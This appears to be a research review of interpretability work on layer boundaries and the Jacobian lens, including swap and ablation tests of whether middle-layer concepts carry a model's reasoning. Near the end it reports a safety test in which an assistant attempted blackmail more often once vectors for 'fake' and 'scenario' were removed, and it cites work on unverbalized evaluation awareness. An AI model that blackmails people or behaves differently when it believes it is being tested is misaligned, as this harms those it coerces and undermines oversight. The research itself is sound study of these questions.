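*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tracks the probability of a word in a 28-layer model, with and without an instruction not to use it. The probability is near zero through layer 21 in every condition. With the instruction, it peaks around layer 25 and then falls when the model obeys, but keeps rising when the model disobeys. In the disobedient cases, the probability of words that the prompt strongly suggests ends at 0.86, compared with 0.94 without the instruction. The last few layers therefore show opposite trends for the same kind of prompt, and averaging over both outcomes would hide them. Describing these layers only as sharpening the prediction would miss the cases where the prediction changes.

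### Does the region move, or only the readout?

When an answer becomes readable six layers later in one kind of prompt than in another, the region that computes it may have moved, or the region may be fixed and the answer may become readable at a different point within it. For example, suppose the answer's score starts at 0 at layer 16 and rises by 0.5 per layer in both prompts. If the strongest competing word has a score of 2 in one prompt and 5 in the other, the answer matches it at layer 20 in the first and layer 26 in the second, even though each layer adds the same amount to the answer's score in both.

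To tell whether the region has moved or only the readout has, researchers can locate the boundary separately for each kind of prompt, using a measure that doesn't depend on whether the answer is readable. If the region has moved, this boundary should shift with the readout; otherwise it should stay where it is.

Gupta and colleagues' patching experiment is one way to do this. They copied the state at the answer position in a sentiment question into a multiple-choice question at the same layer. When they copied it at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter from A to D. At later layers, it answered "positive" or "negative". The switch occurs once the position has stopped taking its set of possible answers from the surrounding prompt, and researchers can find it without a lens. They could repeat the experiment with easy and hard pairs of questions. If the answers become readable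 at layer 20 for easy pairs and layer 26 for hard pairs, but the switch occurs at layer 18 for both, the region is probably fixed. Switches at layers 18 and 24 would suggest that it has moved. In that case, deleting short runs of layers, with the controls from the previous section, should show the same shift in where the damage occurs.

Some evidence favours fixed regions. In *Isotropy Cliffs*, Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026) measured how evenly the variation between states is spread across dimensions in five models answering multiple-choice questions. In each model, this evenness dropped sharply between two particular layers, and states for the same answer began to cluster together. They report that the drop stayed in the same place across four sets of questions, four prompt formats and different numbers of worked examples. Its steepness varied and was strongly associated with accuracy.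 This pattern is consistent with a fixed region whose readout varies. However, they chose the layers by inspecting the curves rather than by applying one rule to every setting, so they could have missed small shifts.

Coskun and colleagues also removed the ten directions with the most variation at layers around the drop. Doing this just after the drop lowered accuracy by up to 40%, while doing it earlier had little effect. This supports the view that the model changes how it stores its answer at that depth. It is weaker evidence that the drop itself matters, because those directions carry the answer after the drop, so removing them deletes it. Qwen3-8B largely recovered in later layers.

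*Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* compares five families of prompts with controlled meanings, but its fixed boundary can't show movement between them.

The family-relations study provides the best evidence that processing can move between layers with the input. Longer stories changed the layers over which information passed between positions, most clearly after fine-tuning. In the LoRA models, this happened even though the logit lens showed answers at about the same depth for every story length. A stable logit-lens readout therefore doesn't show that a region is fixed.

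The depth at which an answer becomes readable varies with the input, while some coarser boundaries seem to stay fixed within a given model. The evidence for fixed boundaries comes largely from multiple-choice questions, which all end by asking for a single label. It may not extend to open-ended writing, where the next token could be a comma or the result of a calculation.

### Reporting stability over inputs

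A study that claims a stable boundary should report at least the following:

1. **Prompt families.** Choose them before looking at the curves, and vary one thing at a time, such as difficulty, format, length or type of token. Give the boundary and its interval for each family as well as for the whole set.
2. **Distributions.** Plot the settling layer of every token. Report when the final answer first appears, when it last changes, and how many tokens never reach the correct answer.
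3. **Outcomes.** Include correct and incorrect answers, and show them separately.
4. **Resampling.** Resample whole prompt families, because tokens from the same family tend to settle at similar depths. Suppose there are ten families of 200 tokens, and the settling layer has a standard deviation of 3 between families and 6 within them. Treating all 2,000 tokens as independent gives a standard error of 0.15 layers for the mean. Accounting for the families gives 0.96.
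5. **Dropped layers.** Repeat the analysis with each layer left out in turn. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) recommends this after finding that two apparent differences across a band of late layers both depended on layer 45 of one model.
6. **Held-out tasks.** Fix the rule and the boundary on some tasks, then test them on tasks of a different kind. Another set of multiple-choice questions is a weak test of a boundary found on multiple-choice questions. Translation or free writing would be a stronger one.
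7. **A second measure.** Locate the boundary in each family without a lens, and report whether it shifts by the same number of layers as the readout.

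## How far boundaries agree across models and methods

A boundary that stays at one depth for every input to a model can still fall at a different depth in another model or under another method. The table below collects reported boundaries, most of them from studies already described. The rest come from two new sources. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) applied the J-lens to an ordinary 64-layer model, Qwen3.6-27B, and to two models that run the same layers repeatedly. In *J-space, open models*, Elie reports J-lens measurements on six open models. Elie's study is informal. An AI agent ran it almost autonomously and wrote most of the text, and Elie claims no expertise in the field.

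The table gives each layer's position as its index, counted from zero, divided by the index of the model's last layer, so that all layers are on one scale. Where a study defines a middle region, the two figures are the positions of the region's first and last layers. A single figure means the study reports only one clear change.

| Study | Year | Model | Method | Boundaries (% of depth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
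| Gurnee and colleagues | 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | J-lens statistics | 38 and 92 |
| Gong and colleagues | 2026 | Llama-3.1-8B | J-lens statistics | 13 and 94 |
| Gong and colleagues | 2026 | Gemma-3-12B | J-lens statistics | 13 and 94 |
| Gong and colleagues | 2026 | Qwen3-14B | J-lens statistics | 15 and 95 |
| Gong and colleagues | 2026 | Qwen3.6-27B | J-lens statistics | 13 and 94 |
| Gong and colleagues | 2026 | Llama-3.3-70B | J-lens statistics | 43 and 95 |
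| Wang and Reid | 2026 | Qwen3.6-27B | Range used for J-lens experiments | 38 and 76 |
| Wang and Reid | 2026 | Ouro-2.6B | The same, within each of four loops | 51 and 85 |
| Elie | 2026 | Six open models | Effect of a small change on later tokens | 60–70 |
| Lombardo and colleagues | 2026 | Eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models | Tuned lens matrices | 20 and 79 on average |
| Shao and colleagues | 2026 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Similarity between languages | 6 and 94 |
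| Shao and colleagues | 2026 | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Similarity between languages | 11 and 93 |
| Westerhoff and colleagues | 2026 | Qwen3-8B | Skipping and repeating layers | 17 and 71 |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | 2025 | Several open models | Entropy of the states | 20 and 85 |
| Fu and colleagues | 2025 | GPT-2, 12 layers | Rank of each layer's transformation | 27 |
| Csordás and colleagues | 2025 | Llama 3.1 70B | Effect of skipping a layer on later ones | About 50 |
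| Lad and colleagues | 2024 | GPT-2 and Pythia | Neuron types and layer swaps | About 50 |

A three-part pattern recurs, but the depths of its boundaries vary widely. In ordinary models, the middle region starts between 6% and 43% of the way through the layers and ends between about 60% and 95%.

The pattern alone is weak evidence that models share an organisation. In almost any working model, the first and last layers would differ from the middle ones, because the model starts from single tokens and finishes with scores for the next token. Some methods also build in part of the pattern. Lombardo and colleagues use two breakpoints, and *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* fixes the first boundary.

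Some apparent agreement arises because one study reuses another's range. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) takes the 38–92% range from Claude and maps it onto the 63 layers for which it has lenses. This is a sensible way to choose layers without looking at the results, but it isn't a second measurement of the boundary.

The late boundaries fall into two groups, which may mark different events. Gurnee, Gong, Shao and their colleagues all end the middle region at 92–95% of depth, where readouts turn into next-word predictions. Elie measured how much a small change to one position's state affects the output at later positions. At most a quarter of the immediate effect reached the next token, and only 3–6% did in the deepest layers. This share dropped in all six models at 60–70% of depth, where Elie ends the middle region. Csordás and colleagues found a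 similar loss of influence on later positions at about 50%. A model's layers may therefore largely stop affecting later positions well before their readouts match the next word.

### Choosing bands for five models

Gong and colleagues chose a band of middle layers in each model for their Concept Lens tests. They combined CKA with nearly the same four statistics that Gurnee and colleagues used for Claude: next-token prediction, excess kurtosis, persistence and effective dimension.

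The chosen band starts after the rapid changes in the early layers and ends before the final shift towards predicting the next token. Gong and colleagues considered all the measures together so that one noisy curve could not determine a boundary. They fixed the bands before looking at the test results, which kept them from picking the layers that made their method look best. But they chose the bands by judgement, without a numerical threshold, so another team could not reproduce them exactly.

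The five bands end at a similar relative depth. They leave out the last two layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, the last three of Gemma-3-12B, and the last four of Qwen3.6-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, which is 5–6% of the layers in each model. The number of omitted layers is therefore closer to a fixed share of depth than to a fixed count. Lombardo and colleagues instead found a last phase that hardly grew with depth, but their last phase is also several times longer. Because the five bands were chosen by eye, they can't establish a difference of one or two layers.

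Kurtosis was the least dependable measure. Unlike in Claude, it spikes in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B and starts high in Gemma, before the other measures settle. Gong and colleagues suggest that early concentration can reflect the current token's embedding or an uneven spread of the lens vectors. Kurtosis also fluctuates locally in both Qwen models, with several peaks in Qwen3-14B and rises and falls within the band in Qwen3.6-27B. For these models, the researchers followed the sustained trends in the other measures. That is reasonable, but a study using only kurtosis could have found several boundaries in the same model.

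The width of the band affects comparisons between models. Qwen3.6-27B has 52 layers in which a phrase can reach the top ten, and Llama-3.1-8B has 26. Comparisons between lenses on one model are fairer because the band is the same for every lens.

### Do the models differ, or the definitions?

In Llama-3.1-8B, the first transition is largely over by layer 4 of 32. Shao and colleagues place a boundary at layer 2 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an earlier model that also has 32 layers. The band in Claude Sonnet 4.5 starts more than a third of the way through the layers. These differences don't necessarily mean that small Llama models finish processing their input much earlier than Claude does.

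The two Llama results measure different things, so they support each other less than they seem to. Shao and colleagues' rule marks the layer where the similarity between languages starts to grow more slowly, but in their English and Chinese example the similarity keeps rising until layer 12. Placing the boundary at the halfway point of that rise would also give layer 2, while placing it at the end would give layer 12, which is at 39% of depth, next to Claude's boundary. Llama's boundary can therefore look very different from Claude's or almost identical to it, depending on which rule is applied to the same curve.

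Qwen3.6-27B allows a cleaner test because two teams studied it with the J-lens. Gong and colleagues use layers 8–59, and Wang and Reid use layers 24–48. Their starting points differ by 25 percentage points of model depth, as much as those of two different models, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude.

Wang and Reid's counts show how such a gap can arise. They rebuilt each state from up to 25 J-lens vectors and counted how often the vectors for certain words appeared with at least a minimum weight. On a prompt about the largest land animal, the count for words that the model never wrote was zero below layer 20, then 42 in layers 24–48 and 37 from layer 55 upward. The procedure did select some of these words in early layers, but with weights too small to count, so a lower minimum would move the start of the band to an earlier layer.

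The band's upper boundary is no more certain than its lower one. On one prompt, the unspoken words were more common per layer above layer 55 than inside the band, which would extend the band almost to the output. On a prompt about sport, the unspoken sport words were counted 123 times in the band and not at all in the last eight layers, which would end the band earlier.

Llama-3.3-70B is the best evidence that boundaries also differ between models. The same team applied the same measures to all five models, and in this one the geometry and persistence settled only around layer 34 of 80. Its band starts about 30 percentage points of depth later than that of Llama-3.1-8B. Judging the boundaries by eye could account for a few layers of this difference, but probably not all of it.

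Some differences between models are therefore probably real. But the boundaries in Llama-3.1-8B and Claude differ by no more than the boundaries that two definitions give for a single model, so this difference doesn't yet show that functions are distributed differently across the two models' layers.

### Vision-language models and refitted lenses

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extended the comparison to vision-language models, testing three sizes each of Qwen3-VL, DeepSeek-VL2 and Gemma 3. In these models, a vision encoder turns an image into vectors, which a language decoder processes along with the text. Huang and Wang fitted J-lenses to the decoder using pictures with questions and answers. They gave image, text and formatting tokens equal total weight because image tokens would otherwise dominate the average.

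In the Qwen and DeepSeek models, the early decoder layers have similar geometry, and the effective dimension rises sharply near the start of the estimated middle region. In Gemma, by contrast, the lens vectors keep much the same arrangement through most of the decoder. Their effective dimension rises mainly near the output in the 4B and 27B versions and stays low throughout the 12B version.

Huang and Wang placed all the boundaries by hand and drew them as shaded ranges without listing layer numbers, so the table above leaves them out. For Gemma, they relied less on geometry and more on where the final prediction and relevant concepts became readable. This weakens one of their main comparisons, which found that the final predicted token entered the lens's top eight mostly within the estimated middle region in all nine models. For Gemma, that rise helped to define the region. They acknowledge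 that these readouts can't independently confirm the boundaries.

Gemma's unusual geometry may also arise because Huang and Wang's formula for a token's direction omits the learned scale from the final normalisation. In the forum post on Gemma-4-31B, clear blocks appeared only after this scale was included. Gong and colleagues also include it, and they found a coherent middle region in Gemma-3-12B, one of the models Huang and Wang studied. Recomputing the nine maps with the scale included would show whether Gemma is an exception.

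The data used to fit the lens could also cause disagreement. Huang and Wang refitted the lens for Qwen3-VL-8B on 1, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 prompts. The broad division between early and late layers was visible with a single prompt, and the map from 100 prompts closely resembled the one from 1,000. Elie reports a CKA of about 0.997 between two independent fits of the same model, compared with about 0.5 to 0.7 between different models at the same relative depth. Having too few prompts is therefore unlikely to explain gaps of 25 points.

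The refits covered one model and varied only the number of prompts, not the kind of text. Huang and Wang also compared the maps by eye, without locating the boundary in each. Elie warns that the lens is an average over particular texts and changes with them. Passage length can matter too. In one middle layer of a Qwen model, the effect on the output 96 tokens later was 56% of the effect 12 tokens later with 128-token passages, but 26% with 4,096-token passages. A threshold on this ratio could easily give different boundaries for the two lengths.

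### Models that reuse their layers

A looped transformer applies the same layers several times in one pass, so it can be deep without having many distinct layers. If the middle region depends on particular weights, it should reappear each time the model runs them, whereas it should appear once if it depends only on the distance from input to output.

Wang and Reid tested two such models. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times and is trained to predict the next token from the state at the end of every loop. Huginn-0125 has two opening layers, a core of four layers that ran 16 times in these tests, and two closing layers. Its training scores only the final output. A single lens aimed at the final output worked badly on both models, and in Ouro it showed only punctuation throughout the first three loops. So Wang and Reid fitted additional lenses aimed at the ends of intermediate loops.

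These lenses show a middle band in every loop of Ouro, at layers 24–40 of the 48. The band differs from the other layers only in degree. In the fourth loop, it had 22.3 counted words per layer, compared with 16.6 in the other layers. The words in the band also change between loops. For a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", they included "boots" and "footwear" in the first loop and "Italy" in the second.

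Ouro also has a late transition at the end of every loop. The logit lens's top token matched the model's output for 1–7% of tokens in the middle of a loop and 64–71% at the loop ends. Ouro is trained to make a prediction at the end of each of its four loops, while ordinary models are trained to make one only at the final layer. This suggests that the late boundary in ordinary models is largely a result of where they are trained to predict.

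Huginn has no band at a fixed depth, and its readable range moved with the lens's target. For a question about the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" ranked first at repetitions 2–3 through a lens aimed at repetition 4, at repetition 7 through one aimed at repetition 8, and at repetitions 14–15 through one aimed at the final output. Wang and Reid then gave every layer a lens whose target was at most one repetition away. The count of readable words was 5 in the first stretch, stayed between 31 and 44 through most of the core, and jumped to 92 at the closing layers. Content had seemed to build up with depth when there were only four targets because the distances between layers and their targets were uneven.

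The same problem could affect maps of ordinary models. A standard J-lens has its target at or near the final layer, so the earliest layers are the furthest from it. Part of the early boundary may therefore reflect the distance at which the lens stops working. A single fixed distance can't explain all of it, because the bands that Gong and colleagues chose start 27 layers below the last layer in Llama-3.1-8B and 55 below in Qwen3.6-27B. Fitting lenses with nearer targets in an ordinary model would show how much of the early boundary remains.

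The band repeats four times in one looped model and doesn't appear as a fixed range of layers in the other. The two models differ in design, training and size, so the comparison doesn't show which difference is responsible. Describing the band with a single pair of percentages would be misleading for either model.

### Size, training stage and post-training

The five bands from Gong and colleagues show no simple effect of size. The band starts latest in the largest model, but it starts at the same relative depth in Qwen3.6-27B as in Llama-3.1-8B. Lombardo and colleagues found that extra layers mostly lengthen the middle phase, so their first boundary tends to fall at a lower percentage of depth in deeper models. Llama-3.3-70B shows the opposite pattern, though under a different measure.

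*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) compares J-lens vectors for the same 1,456 words across 23 base models from five families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters, at 16 evenly spaced depths. Between models from different families, CKA rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 at 87% of depth. It was 0.002 when the words were shuffled and 0.64 for the unembedding vectors alone. Different models' lens vectors are therefore less alike than their unembedding vectors at the first layer, but more alike near the top. This fits the J-lens rows of the table, where late boundaries agree better than early ones.

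Similarity in the late layers also rose with size, by about 0.05 for every tenfold increase in parameters, but most of the growth came below a billion parameters. Murphy and Brostow paired layers at the same percentage of depth and did not set boundaries. This pairing would mismatch regions if one model's middle starts at 13% and another's at 43%. Comparing every layer of one model with every layer of the other would reveal such a shift without any threshold.

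There is much less evidence about when regions form during training. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* covers 24 checkpoints from pretraining through long-context training. For each checkpoint, it gives the lens's effect on 32 random directions at layer 20. Only the final model has full matrices, which cover 16 layers. The data can therefore show change over training at one depth, but not a boundary forming or moving. The random-weight controls described earlier suggest that training creates some of the structure, but they don't show when.

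Gong and colleagues studied instruction-tuned models, while Murphy and Brostow studied base models, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of post-training. Wang and Reid tested for this effect directly by repeating their analysis on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a version of Ouro fine-tuned for reasoning on about 8.3 million examples. The main results that depend on the loop structure changed by only a few points. This agrees with an earlier finding that a tuned lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on its chat version.

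Fine-tuning made one transition more abrupt. In Wang and Reid's version of the blended-input test, the transition width fell from 0.55 to 0.20. Qwen3.6-27B had a width of 0.10. Two models could therefore have a boundary at the same depth but differ greatly in its sharpness, so studies should report both depth and sharpness.

### What would make boundaries comparable

A comparison between models needs one definition of a boundary, fixed before anyone sees the curves. The comparison should cover every layer, because sparse sampling adds its own error, and use the same texts for every model. Tokenizers split text differently, so matching positions by word is better than matching them by token number. Researchers should report each boundary with an uncertainty interval, computed by resampling the texts. They should also train the same architecture several times from different random seeds. If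 the boundary moves by five points between seeds, a five-point difference between two model families is weak evidence that the families differ.

No study in the table seems to meet all five conditions, but some meet several:

| Condition | Closest so far |
|---|---|
| One definition fixed in advance | Lombardo and colleagues apply one computed rule to eight models; Gong and colleagues fix bands before testing, but by eye |
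| Every layer sampled | Wang and Reid fit lenses at every layer before the last in three models |
| The same texts | Wang and Reid use the same 1,000 passages for three models; Lombardo and colleagues use one corpus for eight |
| Uncertainty intervals | Lombardo and colleagues report how boundaries vary with a setting of the method, but not with the texts |
| Several training seeds | None |

Murphy and Brostow give 95% intervals for the similarity between models, and Huang and Wang give them for several readout curves, but neither set of intervals measures how far a boundary might move. Elie's repeated fits measure variation in the lens, not between training runs.

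Training several large models from scratch is expensive, but researchers could start with the five models from Gong and colleagues. For each model, they could mark the layer where persistence first reaches half its plateau and resample documents to estimate an interval for that layer. If Llama-3.3-70B still started about 30 points later than the rest, judgement by eye could no longer explain the gap. If the five starting points moved closer together, most of the disagreement over early boundaries would probably be about definitions.

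## Whether the middle region carries the model's reasoning

If the Jacobian lens shows "spider" in a middle layer, the word is readable there, but the model may never use it. According to the workspace account, the concepts readable in the middle region are also the ones the model uses when it reports what it is thinking and when it works through a problem silently. To test this, researchers change those concepts inside the running model and check whether its reports and conclusions change to match.

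### Changing the hidden step of a question

A common test uses two-step (two-hop or multi-hop) questions. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider and then recall how many legs spiders have. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer. In the closest precedent that Gurnee and colleagues cite, Li and colleagues decoded such hidden words from middle layers with the logit lens, then redirected the model's answers by altering the states along the decoded directions. The basic finding therefore predates the J-lens and doesn't depend on it.

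Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping J-lens vectors at every token position. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the top answer from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the hidden word. The top answer fit the new word in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swaps can also change what the model plans to write. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model continued with a line ending in "the coming fight", and the lens showed "fight" before the model had written any of that line. After a swap replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so the model had used the planned rhyme to choose an earlier word.

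A successful swap doesn't prove that the model took two steps. Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond to the paper, and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, considers a simpler explanation. The vectors for related words might add up like this:

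Paris ≈ France + capital city

Beijing ≈ China + capital city

A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne could find "French" and "capital city" in parallel and add them, without identifying France as a separate step. Even then, swapping "France" for "China" would change the answer from "Paris" to "Beijing".

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether swapping the hidden word's vector works only because that vector contains part of the answer. If so, swapping the hidden word and swapping the answer should take effect at the same depth. They applied both swaps at different depths, and the hidden-word swap took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth. Nanda considers this good evidence against the simpler explanation in Claude.

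The intermediate results of longer calculations also appear in order. On "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", 21 reached the top of the J-lens ranking in Opus 4.5 at about layer 71 on the 0–100 scale. The next result, 42, did so about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. The same depths mattered causally in activation patching experiments. Because the researchers sampled only some layers, the order of the steps is more certain than the spacing between them.

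### Splitting a concept's representation

A model's representation of "China" may lie partly inside the J-space and partly outside it. To compare the two parts, Gurnee and colleagues built representations of concepts without using the J-lens. For each concept, they recorded the model's state just before it responded to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. They then approximated the result with 16 J-lens vectors. This approximation, the J-space part, held only about 6–7% of the variance.

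They used these parts in a test of verbal report. The model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers swapped its choice for another item that wasn't among its ten most likely answers and counted how often the new item entered the top five.

For two-step questions, the researchers built each hidden word's representation from prompts that implied the word in different ways and asked different questions about it. The J-space part used 25 vectors and accounted for about 10–15% of the variance. The test measured how often the answer implied by the new word ranked first.

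| Swap | Report: new item in top five | Two-step question: new answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space clamped | 0% | 6% |

The last row tests whether the remainder works by putting the concept back into the J-space at later layers. To prevent this, the researchers clamped the concept's J-lens coordinates, holding them at their values from the unaltered run.

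The report results are weaker evidence than they appear. The J-lens vector for "Rugby" is by definition the direction that tends to make the model say "Rugby", so a high success rate is unsurprising, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. They also rescaled every change to the same size. A part with 6.5% of the variance has about a quarter of the full vector's length (√0.065 ≈ 0.25), so rescaling amplified it almost four times as much as the remainder. The comparison of 59% with 5% therefore measures the effects of equal-sized changes, not how much each part contributes in an ordinary run.

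Clamping also adds little to the report test. Near the output, a word's J-lens vector is almost the same as its row in the unembedding matrix. Holding the coordinate along that vector fixed at every layer therefore holds the word's score roughly fixed too, so the model could hardly name the new item, whichever internal path it used.

The two-step test avoids this problem because it clamps "China", and the model could still output the answer, "Beijing". Clamping reduced the remainder's success rate from 28% to 6%, which is good evidence that most of the remainder's effect passed through the J-space. However, without clamping, changing only what lies outside the J-space redirected the answer 28% of the time.

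### Tasks that use the J-space and tasks that don't

If the middle region holds the material for deliberate reasoning, changing a piece of information there should alter some uses of it and leave others alone. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. They then replaced the J-lens vector for the passage's language with the vector for another language, for example "Spanish" with "French".

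When asked to name the language, the model output "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it switched from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. The word "Spanish" appeared in the readouts at similar rates in every task, so the readouts alone could not have shown which tasks depended on it.

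A second experiment used line length, which models track in order to break lines at the right place. While the model was continuing a passage, no numbers appeared in the J-lens readouts, and swapping number words in the J-space didn't change where it broke the line. When asked how long a line was, the model answered "46", and a swap that replaced the forties with the sixties changed the answer to "65". When it was asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed its answer from "F" to "S". The model had the same information in every case, but the J-space mattered only when the model had to report the number or do something further with it.

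To test a wider range of tasks, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers. Light, medium and heavy versions of this ablation covered different ranges of layers. Accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to close to zero under the heavy version. Predictions on ordinary text changed much less at most positions.

Ablation affected the fourteen tasks unevenly. Even heavy ablation hardly changed performance on multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), judging sentiment, judging whether sentences were grammatical, picking the odd one out, or finding an answer in a passage. But the ablated Sonnet 4.5 fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 on analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets, decoding a simple cipher, trivia and two-step questions. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, it did much better when it wrote out its steps than when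 it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing the steps down reduces the need to hold them internally.

The form of the answer could explain part of this pattern. In most of the spared tasks, the model chooses from a few options or copies words from a passage, while in most of the damaged ones it has to produce its own words. MMLU and the free-answer trivia test both draw on stored knowledge, but only MMLU, which is multiple-choice, was spared. Multiple-choice versions of the two-step questions would help separate the effect of reasoning from that of answer format. The GSM8K result is harder to explain this way, because writing out the steps requires much more text than giving a number.

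The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space also risks being circular. Gurnee and colleagues call the unaffected tasks "automatic" and suggest that independence from the J-space could define automatic processing in a model. Under that definition, automatic tasks would bypass the J-space whatever the experiments found. Researchers can test the claim only if they classify the tasks beforehand, and Gurnee and colleagues say that they can't yet predict which group an arbitrary task will fall into.

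### Early and late layers of the band

Different parts of the middle region do different things. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory, suggested that Anthropic adapt a test of conscious control. In the resulting experiment, the model was given a passage that implied a concept without naming it. For example, one passage implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The model had to name either the implied concept or something else from the same category. The researchers removed the concept's J-lens vector from either the first or the last part of the middle region.

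| Layers ablated | Told to name the concept | Told to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Early part of the band | Almost unaffected | Failed to avoid it about five times as often |
| Late part of the band | Less likely to name it | Less likely to say it |

The vector for "France" tends to make the model say "France", so removing the late vector has the expected effect of making the word less likely. Removing the early vector, however, made the model say "France" more often when told not to. This suggests that the model uses the early representation to identify the word to avoid and the late one to select its output.

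The middle-region claim depends on this kind of separation between thinking and wording. But the separation also divides the middle region itself, which complicates the idea that the region has a single function. Ablating the whole region would combine these two opposite effects on avoidance.

Dehaene and Naccache also describe a preliminary test of memory over a gap. The first word of each sequence determined the last, so a sequence that started with "violin" always ended with "river". Ablating the J-space impaired the prediction of the last word when many unrelated words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent. If this result holds up, it would connect the J-space with keeping information available, but longer gaps also make the task harder, and any damage may impair harder tasks more.

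### The selection objection

The J-lens picks directions by their average effect on the model's output, so the finding that they affect the output is partly a result of how they were chosen. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness and moral status in AI, raise this point about the J-space's wide influence. They argue that the J-lens should find vectors with large internal effects even if those vectors act in different ways and have little else in common. Measurements by Ostrow and colleagues support the premise. In open models, the J-lens was better than other linear methods at finding slowly changing features strongly connected to the output.

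Suppose a model stores "China" along two directions and uses both. A push of length 1 along the first changes the final state by 4 units, and the same push along the second changes it by 1. If their effects are equally consistent, the J-lens will give more weight to the first. Swaps of equal length along the two directions will make the first look four times as important, although it may have no special role in reasoning.

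As one control in the broad ablation, Gurnee and colleagues never removed a vector for any of the ten most likely next tokens, so that the damage wouldn't come just from deleting the next word. But this protects only the next word. The J-lens also picks up words that the model may say later, and removing those could damage a translation or a sonnet without affecting reasoning.

In one experiment, removing J-lens vectors made the model describe its experiences in flatter, more mechanical language, while other perturbations of the same size left its language nearly unchanged. This rules out the size of the change as the explanation. It doesn't rule out a stronger influence on the output, because a typical random direction has much less downstream effect than a J-lens vector of the same length. A stricter control would use directions that change the final state as strongly as J-lens vectors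 do but don't correspond to words.

The best evidence against the objection comes from effects that the selection wouldn't predict. The lens selected the vector for "ant" because it promotes "ant", but in the spider question it promoted "6". The same language swap changed the model's answers to questions but not its continuation, whereas a generally strong intervention should disturb both. Removing the early vector for "France" made the model more likely to say "France" when told to avoid it, the opposite of what the vector's average effect would suggest. The objection therefore weakens the comparison between the J-space and the rest of the state more than the evidence that models use these words as steps.

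The effects of removing vectors are harder to interpret when the model writes long answers. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that discovered material it could use for blackmail. Removing vectors for words such as "fake" and "scenario" reduced the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested from 71% to 3%. The model then attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before the removal. Nanda points out that the removal may simply stop the model from writing those words, which then changes its written reasoning. The experiment shows that the vectors affect the model's behavior, but not that they do so through silent reasoning.

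### Tests on open models

In the partial replication described in the comparison of lenses, Nanda and two junior researchers repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. Swaps had a weak positive effect in the verbal report test. The researchers had moderate success with an experiment in which the model represents a concept internally while copying an unrelated sentence.

The two-step result matters most for the reasoning claim, but it was ambiguous. Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the hidden word, so Qwen may have been adding "French" to "capital city" instead of taking two steps. Questions with less familiar pairs would be a better test. Nanda is still convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, and that the J-space approximates it.

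Researchers found that when Qwen processed text whose type was unclear, such as a pun or an unfinished poem, the J-lens often showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" or "this sentence". They then pushed the model's internal states away from these tokens. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the unaltered model identified the pun, while the altered one praised the nutritional value of eggs. Across three kinds of wordplay, the altered model identified the context less often.

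This suggests that the middle region can hold a marker for a task the model has set itself, as well as facts about the subject. The evidence is preliminary. The test used only six prompts, which the team chose because the tokens were prominent in them. Removing the tokens' vectors had little effect, and strong steering can disrupt a model in other ways.

Wang and Reid ran ablations on Qwen, the ordinary transformer in their comparison with looped models. Removing the J-lens vector for the concept that a question was about left Qwen's answer unchanged in 72% of cases, while removing an unrelated word's vector never changed the answer. The concept's vector therefore affects the answer but is usually not necessary for it. Removing the vector for the answer itself had a larger effect, with only 53% of answers unchanged.

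Their looped models help explain why a single deletion can have so little effect. In Ouro, removing a concept during only the second loop never changed the answer, because later loops recomputed the concept. Removing ten directions did have an effect. Removing one vector can therefore understate how much a region contributes.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a case that goes against the J-space claim. The researchers swapped either the J-space part of a state or everything outside it, then measured the model's acceptance rate. Swapping the J-space part left the rate at 45–47%, with either 5 or 200 vectors. Swapping the rest reduced it to zero. A random change of the same size outside the J-space left the rate at 35%, so most of the effect came from specific information in that part of the state. At that position, the J-lens showed only words of narration, such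 as "but" and "instead".

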